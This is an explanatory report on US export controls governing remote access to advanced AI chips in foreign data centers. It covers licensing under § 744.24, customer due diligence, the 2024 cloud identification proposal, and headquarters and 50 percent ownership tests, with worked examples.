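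The developer may lose little by splitting the order. Training a single large model across two cities is slow and awkward, because the servers exchange data constantly and the connection between cities is far slower than the one inside a data center. But the developer loses almost nothing by serving users from two places, or by running a hundred small experiments in each. If the developer joins the two clusters with its own software, someone could argue that it has "linked" the data centers, but the providers would need a licence only if they knew about the connection.

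### Licences and the exception for recommender systems

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, so the control is not a ban on serving Chinese companies. BIS could approve most applications, attach conditions, or refuse nearly all of them without changing the regulation. It does not normally publish individual licensing decisions, so outsiders may struggle to tell which of these it is doing.

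Computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video in an app or the products on a shopping site, needs no licence at any scale. BIS exempted these systems because it does not see the same threat to national security in them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption applies only if the computing is exclusively for recommender systems and reporting requirements are met.

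The exception is very important commercially, since Alibaba and ByteDance are among the known tenants and recommendations are central to both businesses. It is also the hardest part of the rule to verify. A provider can apply § 744.24 to every other tenant by establishing who the company is and counting its chips, but if a tenant claims the exception, the provider has to know what the chips are used for. Recommender systems run on the same hardware as language models, and some now use similar neural networks. A provider of bare-metal servers has no software on the machines that could distinguish the two. The exception also requires that the chips be used exclusively for recommendations, and a tenant can switch a cluster to another job overnight.

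### The duty to investigate customers

BIS wrote that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers" as part of complying with the new control. The factories are included because another part of the rule tightens the checks they make before producing advanced chips for designers in certain countries. The due diligence must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. In ABC News's summary, overseas data centers that serve companies with such ties must identify their end users.

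The due diligence requirement goes further than the licensing test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Providers have to look for "any" D:5 ownership, including a Chinese investor's 10 percent stake in a Singapore company, even though that stake alone would not normally make it a D:5 company. Such a stake is a reason to ask who else owns or controls the company, and finding out takes considerable work.

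Before November 2026, the provider in Johor had little to gain from learning who its tenant's parent company was. Now it has a stated duty to find out, so if it leaves the client's name blank on a contract for 1,000 H100s, an investigator can more easily describe that as wilful avoidance. The knowledge requirement still protects a provider that made reasonable enquiries and received convincing forgeries.

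### The separate requirement for five countries

In the same rule, BIS imposed a second licence requirement that depends only on the destination, regardless of the tenants. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one of those countries, now needs a licence. BIS considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may be sent on to somewhere other than the declared destination. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

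| | Data-center control (§ 744.24) | Five-country control (§ 742.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Foreign data centers in any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| What triggers it | Supplying a D:5 company | Shipping to the country, or a transfer within it |
| Minimum computing power | More than 12,000,000 TPP | None |
| Must the party know about the tenant? | Yes | No |
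| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, with reporting | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, with reporting |
| Review | Case by case | Case by case |

The US exception requires monthly reports, according to Stan. Under the exception, a US cloud company can equip its own data center in Johor without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. But the exception covers only the five-country control. If the US company rents 1,000 of the data center's H100s to a developer in Beijing, it needs a licence under § 744.24 like any other company.

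The two controls work well together in the five countries. Most shipments to Malaysia and Singapore now need a licence, so BIS can use the licences to set conditions on remote access. Before a buyer owns any chips, BIS can require it to identify or report its tenants, and this obligation does not depend on what the buyer later knows or suspects.

The choice of countries has drawn criticism. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), BIS published no country-by-country evidence for the risk, and did not show how much diversion a new licence requirement would stop beyond what better enforcement of the old ones would. Both are fair complaints about a rule that BIS issued without consultation. The agency may have evidence it prefers to keep confidential, but companies in Brazil, for instance, cannot tell from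 the rule what their country would have to do to get off the list.

### Services that began before the rule

Many Chinese tenants were already using foreign data centers when BIS published the rule. A provider that was supplying D:5 companies above the threshold before publication, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A pending application is not enough. The comment period closes only four weeks before that deadline. Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

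A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening to cut off its supply of chips. This is unusual, because someone who acts without a required licence has ordinarily broken the law and can be fined or prosecuted. BIS probably chose this sanction because a tenant who keeps using the same servers for the same work has caused no export, reexport or obvious change of use, so the core of § 744.24 may not apply. The threat is still serious for a business that has to buy new chips every few years.

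The legal status of earlier deployments is more contentious. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about it "contestable" and encourage companies to consider raising concerns with the agency. The disagreement is probably about the meaning of "for" in the November 2023 headquarters test, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a D:5 company. If that means the company that buys or receives the chips, the test never covered a Malaysian provider buying servers for its own data center. If it also means the company whose order the servers will fill, anyone who sold chips for a cluster reserved for a Chinese tenant may have needed a licence all along.

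The narrower reading is better supported. BIS had told companies since 2009 that a remote user receives no item, and in the regulation's example the Chinese company is the cloud provider, not its tenant. BIS also presents § 744.24 as a new control, and much of it would be unnecessary if the old control already covered dedicated clusters. In favour of the wider reading, "for" is broader than "to", and a provider that orders 10,000 chips to fulfil one signed contract is buying them for that customer in the ordinary sense.

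BIS had already unsettled the industry with guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the headquarters requirement was still in force. The guidance also said that "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips "until further notice". According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), this assurance covers data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence. It was necessary because the EAR prohibit anyone from using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. Without it, an operator that discovered a fault in its supplier's paperwork might have had to switch off its servers.

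The wording gives operators limited reassurance. As Holland & Knight (2026) observe, BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and it did not promise to overlook the original shipment. The guidance also does not settle the argument over "for", because BIS may have meant it to cover only data centers that Chinese companies own outside China. If BIS adopts the wider reading, the providers that identified their tenants most carefully before November 2026 will have the most complete records of which deployments were illegal.

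### Chips inside the United States

BIS describes the control as applying both to data centers "wherever located" and to "overseas data centers". The definitions in the EAR resolve most of the apparent conflict, because an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer all involve a foreign country. None of these happens when Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a data center in Virginia, or when the data center later rents them to a company from Beijing. "Wherever located" therefore means in any foreign country, whether or not it is on a list.

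A Chinese developer that wants to rent 758 H100s in Johor needs its provider to obtain a licence, but § 744.24 does not stop it from renting ten times as many in Virginia. The older limits on weapons work, military intelligence and sanctioned parties still apply in Virginia. Chinese companies that have preferred data centers in Southeast Asia may reconsider as licences become necessary there.

BIS cannot easily close this gap by amending the rule, because the whole control is based on movements and changes of use abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS another basis for control. Latham & Watkins explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons to any item subject to the EAR, which includes everything located in the United States. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

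## What providers collect and verify about a customer

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, wherever the servers stood and whether or not any chip moved. BIS never put the rule into force, but the draft lists each field a customer file should contain. Providers have had a practical reason to care about it since November 2026, when BIS told them to investigate who owns their customers.

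The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out processors, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. This includes bare-metal servers and free trials. The bureau was mainly worried about hackers, who could rent a US server, attack from it, abandon it and rent another before investigators identified them. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities.

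### The contents of the file

Commenters told BIS that cloud providers normally asked customers for an email address and a means of payment, and that anything further varied by company. The proposed rule would have set a common minimum. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule's text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

| Item | What the provider would record about a foreign company |
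|---|---|
| Name | Its business name and every other name it has traded under |
| Address | Its principal place of business, and the places from which it will use the service |
| Legal home | The jurisdiction under whose laws it exists |
| Beneficial owners | Every individual who has substantial control of it or owns at least 25 percent, with the same identifying details for each |
| Payment | The source of the money, and a card, account or cryptocurrency wallet number |
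| Contact details | Email address and telephone number |
| Network addresses | The internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit |

BIS left out passport and other national identification numbers because it concluded from public comments that checking them would be unnecessary for establishing someone's identity and too burdensome.

These fields are better suited to finding a hacker than to enforcing chip controls. Whether a shipment of chips needs a licence can depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the draft has fields only for the customer's own place of business and the individuals behind it. A subsidiary in Singapore could fill in every line without naming the company in Beijing that controls it. The draft also has no field for the number of chips, and customers have to say whom they are acting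 for only if they admit to being resellers. A provider using the draft as a template today would have to add fields for all of this.

Even so, the file would have revealed a gap in the Johor example, although the draft would not have bound that provider, which is not a US company. The Singapore company that wanted 1,000 H100s could have supplied its name, address and bank details in an afternoon. It would have had trouble identifying its beneficial owners, who do not appear in its papers, and the provider would then have known to ask who they were.

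### Verification, and what happens when it fails

Under the draft, a provider has to verify a foreign customer and its beneficial owners before opening the account. It may use documents, other methods, or both. A company might send its registration certificate, and the provider might look the company up in the public registry. The second check is more reliable because the customer does not control the registry. If the provider still has doubts, it has to find out more about the people who control the account, including its signatories.

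A provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. BIS did not prescribe particular documents or databases. Each provider would write its own customer identification programme to suit its size, services and risks, and BIS could demand a copy within ten days. This flexibility makes sense for an industry that includes both Amazon and firms with a dozen staff, but it means two providers could examine the same customer and reach different conclusions without either breaking the rule.

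The draft requires the provider to decide in advance when it will refuse an account, when it will close one, and on what terms a customer may use the service while checks continue. It does not require the provider to turn away a customer who fails verification. During the checks, the provider could restrict the customer's access or monitor the account more closely.

Provisional access is reasonable for a small web server but much riskier for a training cluster. In a little over three months, 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. If a provider switches on the cluster while it waits for shareholder records from another jurisdiction, the tenant may finish training a model and download it before the records arrive.

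BIS would not require providers to verify the identity of a customer whose beneficial owners were all US persons. Providers would still have to ask every applicant enough to establish whether it was American, and use reasonable care in checking the claim. The exemption would end if the customer added a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner.

### Keeping, updating and sharing records

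A provider would keep the file for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The file would contain the customer's answers, a copy or description of each document, the methods and results of other checks, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any serious discrepancy. An investigator could use it to see what the provider knew and what it did in response, which is valuable evidence when liability depends on knowledge. The EAR's ordinary retention period is five years, so a provider that now handles licences for its chips has to plan to keep records for longer than the 2024 draft proposed.

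A customer's ownership can change after it signs a contract, so information that was correct at signing may be wrong a year later. The draft requires providers to make customers report new beneficial owners and to recheck customer information periodically, but BIS set no interval for the rechecks. The interval matters a great deal for the five-to-seven-year contracts that Chinese customers have signed in Southeast Asia. A provider that waits for the customer to report a change of control is relying on the party with the most reason to hide it.

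The provider would keep the records. It would have to encrypt or otherwise protect them and show them only to staff who needed them. Law enforcement could ask for a particular file, but BIS would not receive every file. Each year, the provider would send BIS a certification describing its methods, with its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts it could not verify. Providers could share information about security threats with each other. The draft does not create a common register of customers, so it would not have exposed a developer that split a large order between competing providers.

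### Emergency powers and reports on training runs

The proposal rests on a different body of law from the EAR. In January 2021, President Trump (2021) signed Executive Order 13984 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order relies on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that was declared in 2015. The proposal implements orders from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations (Nixon Peabody, 2024). Because this power depends on the customer being foreign rather than on a chip being moved, BIS could use it for servers in Virginia, where § 744.24 does not apply.

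President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a reporting requirement for AI. A US provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. US providers would also have to make their foreign resellers identify customers and pass on similar reports.

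How large is large? BIS planned to define the technical conditions later and update them as AI advanced. Until it did, the order set a line at 10²⁶ operations. The Johor cluster would need about eight years to reach that:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

So the reports would have covered only the largest customers, far above the level at which BIS now requires a licence for chips. A report is also a much weaker control than a licence, since the provider could file it and continue serving the customer. But the reports would have given the government some first-hand information about foreign training runs on US clouds, which it otherwise has to estimate.

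President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), which removed the main legal basis for the training-run reports and the resellers' duties. Executive Order 13984 remains in force, and a March 2026 notice continued the emergency on which it is based (Federal Register, 2026). BIS could therefore still finalize the central part of the proposed rule, which would require US providers to identify their foreign customers, but it has not done so.

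### Objections to the 2024 proposal

BIS asked for comments in 2021, before writing the draft, and received 21. Many commenters supported record-keeping, but several of the objections have come up in every later debate about cloud customers.

Some argued that identity checks would not work because malicious actors are clever enough to evade them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington technology think tank, supported the proposal's goal but also expected its measures to be ineffective. The objection is convincing for small accounts, because a hacker who needs one server for a weekend can use a stolen card and someone else's name. It is less convincing for a company that wants 1,000 chips for a year, which has to deal with the provider's staff and move millions of dollars through a bank. A buyer on that scale is more likely to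 use a real company as a front than to invent one, and a real company has registration papers that pass an identity check.

Commenters also raised privacy concerns, particularly under European and Californian data-protection law. BIS replied that the information it wanted was either not protected or covered by an exemption. Commenters also feared that the proposal's "special measures" would drive foreign customers to non-US cloud companies. These measures would let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country that is a frequent source of cyberattacks. Losing these customers matters for chip controls as well as for US companies' business, because the rule would not cover a tenant who moved to a foreign provider. BIS had accepted that the rule would not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers either.

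To reduce the burden on providers, BIS would have let those with an approved programme for detecting abuse obtain an exemption from customer identification, though not from the training-run reports. This would have been awkward for chip enforcement, because a system that is good at spotting cyberattacks reveals very little about whether a customer who isn't abusing the service has a parent company in Beijing.

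### Approving the data center in advance

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end user programme to data centers in specified countries that wanted advanced chips. Under the programme, which dates from 2007, the US government vets companies in advance so that suppliers can ship them specified items without applying for a licence each time. Approved companies agree to let US officials inspect their sites. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS promised to review data center applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria".

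The bargain gives an operator a commercial reason to cooperate, because it must satisfy the government to get chips quickly and could lose a valuable privilege if it later rents to people it should have refused. The identification requirement in the 2024 cloud proposal offered providers no such reward. But the government approves the operator, not each tenant, so the operator still has to screen the people who rent its chips. The government's confidence in those tenants depends on the quality of that screening and of its own inspections.

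The programme's status is unclear. BIS rewrote it in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has since removed most of that rule. Removing the rewritten version may have revived the original. In November 2026, BIS amended the part of the EAR that contains the programme, but its summary does not mention data-center approvals, so an operator would be wise to check before relying on one. Advance approval would now be more useful to operators in Malaysia or Singapore, whose suppliers need licences for shipments that previously did not require them.

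### Customer checks for chips sold to China

The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China is the only one of these designs that ties customer checks to individual licences. It applies to exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a class that includes Nvidia's H200. BIS will consider an application case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications, and otherwise presumes that it will refuse. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires several things that concern the people who will use the chips remotely:

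- a description, which the exporter obtains from the buyer, of the buyer's procedures for keeping out military users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List;
- confirmation that no such party will get remote access;
- a list of intended remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, verification that it will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees, and will not give a barred party remote access to them.

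Most of a Shanghai cloud company's customers are in China, so the list of remote users is close to a customer list. BIS gets the names in advance, which neither of the 2024 designs would have guaranteed. The names are for screening for military users and listed parties, not for excluding Chinese companies, and an ordinary Chinese developer may rent these chips. The restriction on passing on trained models is also unusual, because BIS has no general control on model weights.

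The regulation's weak point is how the buyer checks its customers. BIS says in its explanation that the buyer must use "rigorous" procedures, but it does not define the word, and the regulation asks only for a description of the procedures. It names no documents or standard of proof, so it gives an applicant less guidance on verifying a customer than the unfinished 2024 draft does. BIS requires an independent US laboratory to test samples of each shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says, but it does not require an independent test of the customer checks. BIS does say it will routinely confirm parts of the certifications. The list covers "intended" users at the time of the application, and the regulation gives no procedure for updating it as the buyer signs up new customers, although BIS could add one as a condition of a particular licence.

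| Design | Who checks | Whom | When | What follows a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal (never in force) | The US provider or its foreign reseller | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Before the account opens, then periodically | The provider refuses, restricts or closes the account under its own procedures; it must drop a reseller that it knows has not corrected faults |
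| Data-center validated end user (status unclear) | The US government | The data-center operator | Before approval, and at later inspections | The operator gets no approval or loses it, and its suppliers need individual licences |
| January 2026 licence policy (in force) | The Chinese buyer screens users; the exporter gathers the evidence and BIS reviews it | Remote users of the exported chips | Before the licence, then as the buyer takes on customers | BIS presumes denial if the certifications are missing, and may refuse a complete application |

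### What the checks cost

Official estimates cover only a small part of the work. BIS expects the January 2026 policy to bring in 100 more licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, and estimates the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, although multiplying its own numbers gives 49.5 hours. Both totals cover only the time it takes to file the form and leave out the main expense, which is what the Chinese buyer spends on investigating its customers. In the 2024 proposal, BIS acknowledged that at least some US providers would face compliance costs, which most commenters had expected to be substantial.

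The cost of checking each customer matters more than the total, because it depends heavily on the size of the order. In an invented but plausible example, an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so 1,000 of them bring in about $17.5 million a year. If the provider spends 40 hours investigating the tenant at $150 an hour, the check costs $6,000, or about 0.03 percent of the first year's revenue. For a student who spends $20 on a weekend project, ten minutes of investigation at the same rate costs $25, so the provider loses money on the account.

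The best argument against collecting full records from everyone is that nearly all cloud customers are of no interest to export enforcement, yet they would bear the delay, the loss of privacy and probably the cost. The 2024 proposal was open to this criticism because it had no minimum size. BIS left one out because a hacker can do serious damage from one cheap server. Training a large model takes much more than that, so for chip controls the full check can wait until a customer asks for a lot of computing power.

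BIS adopted that principle for licences in November 2026. A customer who rents a single server with eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the threshold. For the purposes of § 744.24, a provider can serve thousands of such customers without tracing their parent companies, provided the customers really are separate.

That proviso is hard to meet because a provider that identifies nobody below the threshold might not notice that 95 accounts with one server each belong to the same company and together exceed it. The risk is smaller for training, because the provider itself sets up the fast network that training needs, and building one across 95 apparently unrelated accounts would be unusual. To catch a company that only runs finished models, the provider has to look for payment cards, contact details and network addresses that accounts share, most of which it already has on record.

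A provider also needs to begin the full check before the customer reaches the licence threshold, since tracing the owners of a holding company can take weeks. The check might start at a tenth of the threshold, or about 75 H100s. Few students or small businesses rent that many, and a customer that plans to rent ten times as many has time to provide its documents.

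## Headquarters, nationality and beneficial ownership

Once a provider has a customer's documents, it has to work out whether the company counts as Chinese. A company can be registered in Singapore and headquartered in Beijing, with a Canadian chief executive and investors in Shanghai. US rules use each of these facts, but for different purposes.

| Test | What it depends on | Where US rules use it |
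|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A person's citizenship or permanent residence | Releases of controlled technology to individuals; restrictions on what US persons may do |
| Place of incorporation | The country under whose law a company exists | Deciding whether a company is a US person; exemptions for US companies from some ownership rules |
| Headquarters | Where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its head office | Chip shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries; the data-center control in § 744.24 |
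| Restricted ownership | The stakes that parties on a restricted list hold in a company | Treasury sanctions; the BIS Affiliates Rule, now suspended |

Tests based on headquarters, nationality and beneficial ownership can give different results for the same company. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and for years its largest shareholder was SoftBank of Japan. Chip controls go by the location of its head office, which is in Hangzhou.

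### Why nationality is a poor substitute

The EAR use nationality mainly to control technology. Under the deemed-export rule, for example, sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer counts as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. That makes some sense, because the engineer can take the knowledge home. But when a company rents a training cluster, the company decides what to train and keeps the model, regardless of its staff's nationality.

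A passport check would therefore mistakenly flag a Chinese citizen who runs the AI team at a Malaysian bank and clear a Canadian who runs a laboratory in Beijing. It is also easy to evade. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and local firms supply such directors for a fee. In the Johor example, the company's only local director may know nothing about its business.

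The best argument for considering nationality is that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens as well as organizations to support intelligence work. A Chinese employee abroad might be pressured to comply, perhaps through relatives at home. That is a reason to be careful about who has access to secrets, but not a reason to treat a Malaysian company as Chinese because it employs a Chinese citizen.

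Nationality tests also encourage discrimination, as BIS found when it restricted Americans' work. In October 2022 it limited the help that US persons could give to advanced chip factories in China, even if they worked for a foreign employer, which made American staff a liability to European and Japanese companies. A year later it exempted individual Americans who worked for companies headquartered in allied countries, so the rule depended on the employer's headquarters as well as the employee's nationality. BIS explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that it wanted to end discrimination against these employees.

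Companies can also discriminate by applying export rules too strictly. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizens. Screening cloud customers by passport would mostly inconvenience students, researchers and small-business owners, nearly all of whom stay far below the licence threshold, while a large Chinese developer could avoid the check by having someone of another nationality sign.

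### What counts as a headquarters

The headquarters test is a better fit for chip controls because it applies to a company wherever it operates. A customer counts as a D:5 company if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, so a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary still counts even if it has its own office and management there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "headquartered" in its May 2026 guidance on the test. Most companies have an obvious headquarters, but a company with founders in Beijing, a finance team in Singapore and a mailing address in Dubai does not. US federal courts have faced a similar problem in deciding which state a company belongs to. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the company's "nerve center", the place where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities, and warned that this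 should not be just an office where the company holds board meetings. BIS does not have to follow that decision, but a provider could sensibly ask where the chief executive works, who approves large contracts, and where most of the senior staff live.

It is also unclear how the test applies to the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. A US car maker might own a separate company in Shanghai with a complete local management team. The ultimate parent is American, but the subsidiary's headquarters is arguably in Shanghai, which alone would meet the test. In its 2023 answers, BIS described one company as "located in China but headquartered in the U.S.", which suggests it may look at the headquarters of the whole group. That example concerned chipmaking equipment, however, so a provider with a large customer of this kind would be wise to ask BIS.

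Even country classifications can be complicated. Hong Kong has the same licence requirements as the rest of China, according to BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*. Cyprus, a popular place for holding companies, was still on the printed D:5 list in late 2023, although the State Department had suspended its arms restrictions on the country. BIS explained that Cyprus was effectively off the list because the State Department's version prevails where the two differ. A provider whose software used only the printed list could have turned away Cypriot customers unnecessarily.

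A provider finds a customer's ultimate parent by tracing the chain of companies that control it. Control usually means holding more than half the votes, though a shareholder with fewer may have control through a right to appoint most of the board.

The test leaves a gap when the ultimate owner is a person rather than a company. If a businesswoman in Beijing personally owns all the shares of a Singapore company, that company has no Chinese parent, so the provider has to rely on the location of the company's own headquarters. If she makes every important decision from Beijing, there is a good argument that the headquarters is there too, but a list of shareholders will not show where she makes those decisions.

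### The 50 percent rules

Sanctions officials had to deal with subsidiaries long before chip controls. When the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks a company, US persons must freeze its property and stop doing business with it. A blocked company could otherwise escape these restrictions by moving its business into a new subsidiary, so OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on any sanctions list.

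Until 2025, BIS's Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them as well. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS acknowledged that listed companies could set up new companies to deceive sellers, and that it had to spend a lot of time adding them to the list. This regulation, known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent.

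The rule covered owners on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, and on parts of the Treasury's sanctions list, and BIS added their stakes together. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by a party on the Entity List and 20 percent by one on the military list. Together they own half, so the company would face the strictest licence terms that apply to either owner.

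The Affiliates Rule was also stricter than § 744.24 about what a seller has to know. Liability was strict, so a seller could break the rule without knowing who owned the buyer. A listed party's minority stake did not trigger the restrictions, but BIS called a significant one a "red flag" that the seller had to investigate. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, overlapping board membership could also give a seller reason to know that a listed party might have a stake. The seller then had to determine what percentage the listed party owned. If it could not, it had to resolve the red flag in some other way, find a licence exception, apply for a licence or drop the deal.

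ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that a license application had to state the ownership percentages and how the seller calculated them, or describe the seller's search and why it failed. The firm hoped that BIS would accept a public internet search from small exporters, which lack the government's resources. The request is fair, but such a search would find little about a private holding company.

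Control without 50 percent ownership did not trigger the rule. If a listed company owned 40 percent of a business and appointed its entire board, sellers would have had good reason to worry, but the restrictions would not have applied to the business automatically. BIS could still list such a business by name. It also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

### The Affiliates Rule is still suspended

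The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. They warned that it would automatically take effect again in November 2026 unless BIS acted.

On 9 November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, but only for two months, through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). The same day, China announced that it would continue to suspend its export restrictions on 16 U.S. entities for two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule's future therefore seems to depend on those talks at least as much as on how well it works.

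While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS's list restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick. The suspension does not affect the Treasury's 50 percent rule or the headquarters test. If BIS does nothing further, the Affiliates Rule will return about five weeks before 17 February 2027, the date by which data centers that already serve large Chinese tenants need licences. Providers applying for those licences have good reason to calculate ownership percentages now.

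### A listed company two levels up

The 50 percent calculation starts with the listed parties and moves down the chain. A company is covered if

Σ (percentage owned by each covered owner) ≥ 50

The covered owners are the listed parties and any companies that have already met this condition. The calculation repeats until it adds no more companies.

Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of the customer. Since 60 is more than 50, A is covered. A's entire 50 percent stake in the customer then counts, so the customer is covered too. The listed company's economic share of the customer is much smaller:

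0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30 percent

Whoever controls an intermediate company decides how to vote all of its shares in the customer, so this method of tracing ownership reflects how companies work, though it may look harsh. Davis Polk compares the method to a light switch, because each company in the chain is either fully covered or not covered at all. In a chain of four 50 percent stakes, the last company would be covered even though the listed party's economic share was only 6.25 percent.

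The same method can miss a company in which a listed party has a large interest. In another example from Davis Polk, a listed company owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. The listed company's economic share of C is

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694, or about 69 percent

B is just below the 50 percent ownership threshold, so its stake in C does not count, and the remaining 40 percent is too little for OFAC to consider C blocked. Davis Polk expects BIS to take the same view. A listed company could get this result by selling 2 percent of B to a friendly investor.

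The Treasury has dealt with this risk by negotiating over control as well as ownership. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+, a Russian energy and metals group, after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. It also insisted on independent directors and limits on his voting rights. A seller that applies only the percentage test cannot demand such changes.

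The ultimate-parent test may give a different result in the first chain. Suppose the listed company is in Beijing and a Malaysian company owns the other half of the customer. If the two share control equally, the customer has no single parent and may not be a D:5 company. The Affiliates Rule, if it were in force, would still restrict shipments to it. If the listed company were in Dubai instead, the rule would cover the customer because of its ownership, even though the customer would have no connection to D:5. For a provider that rents out chips without shipping them, the ownership percentage is mainly a reason to investigate further.

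### Three Chinese investors and no parent

Suppose a company is registered and headquartered in Singapore. Three unrelated Chinese investors own 30, 30 and 25 percent, and its Singaporean founders own the remaining 15 percent. Chinese investors together hold 85 percent, but none of them controls the company.

| Test | Result for the company |
|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singaporean |
| Headquarters | Singaporean, provided its managers really run it from there |
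| Ultimate parent | No company above it, unless some of the investors act as one |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Blocked only if blocked investors together hold at least half |
| Affiliates Rule, if it returns | One listed investor is a red flag; any two of the three would bring the company under the restrictions |
| Due diligence under the remote-access rule | The provider has to find and examine the Chinese stakes |

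So if no investor is on a list, the provider may rent the company 10,000 H100s without a licence under § 744.24, despite the 85 percent. The investors' nationality does not change this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires due diligence on ownership or control by "persons in" D:5 countries and Macau, which most naturally refers to the owners' location rather than their nationality.

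The provider's main task is to check that the investors are separate. If the two 30 percent shareholders are subsidiaries of the same Beijing group, that group owns 60 percent and is the ultimate parent. A voting agreement among the three could have much the same effect. State funds are harder to classify. Funds owned by two Chinese cities have different managers but may follow the same national policy, and a government is not a parent company in the ordinary sense.

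BIS could have chosen a test that adds up stakes by country, as the Treasury did in its restrictions on US investment in Chinese technology, which took effect in January 2025. Those restrictions can treat a company as Chinese if Chinese investors together own at least half of it. Such a test would close the gap in this example, but it would also catch companies that took Chinese money and remained independent of China. It also could not replace the headquarters test. ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese users of computing power, might not count as Chinese based on ownership alone, because it has said that global institutional investors own about 60 percent of it.

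### Offshore parents and joint ventures

The ultimate parent of many Chinese technology groups is a Cayman Islands holding company. The reason is usually legitimate, since this structure makes it easier to raise foreign money and sell shares abroad. A cloud provider that checks only where the ultimate parent is registered will find a Caribbean address, so it also has to ask where the parent's managers work.

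In some of these groups, the offshore parent does not own the Chinese operating company, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. Instead, Chinese individuals hold the shares and sign contracts that give the parent control and most of the profits. Lawyers call the operating company a variable interest entity. Alibaba has used this arrangement for parts of its business. A 50 percent calculation counts ownership and not control, so it can fail to link the operating company to the parent. The headquarters test works better here, because the operating company and the offshore parent's managers are normally both in China.

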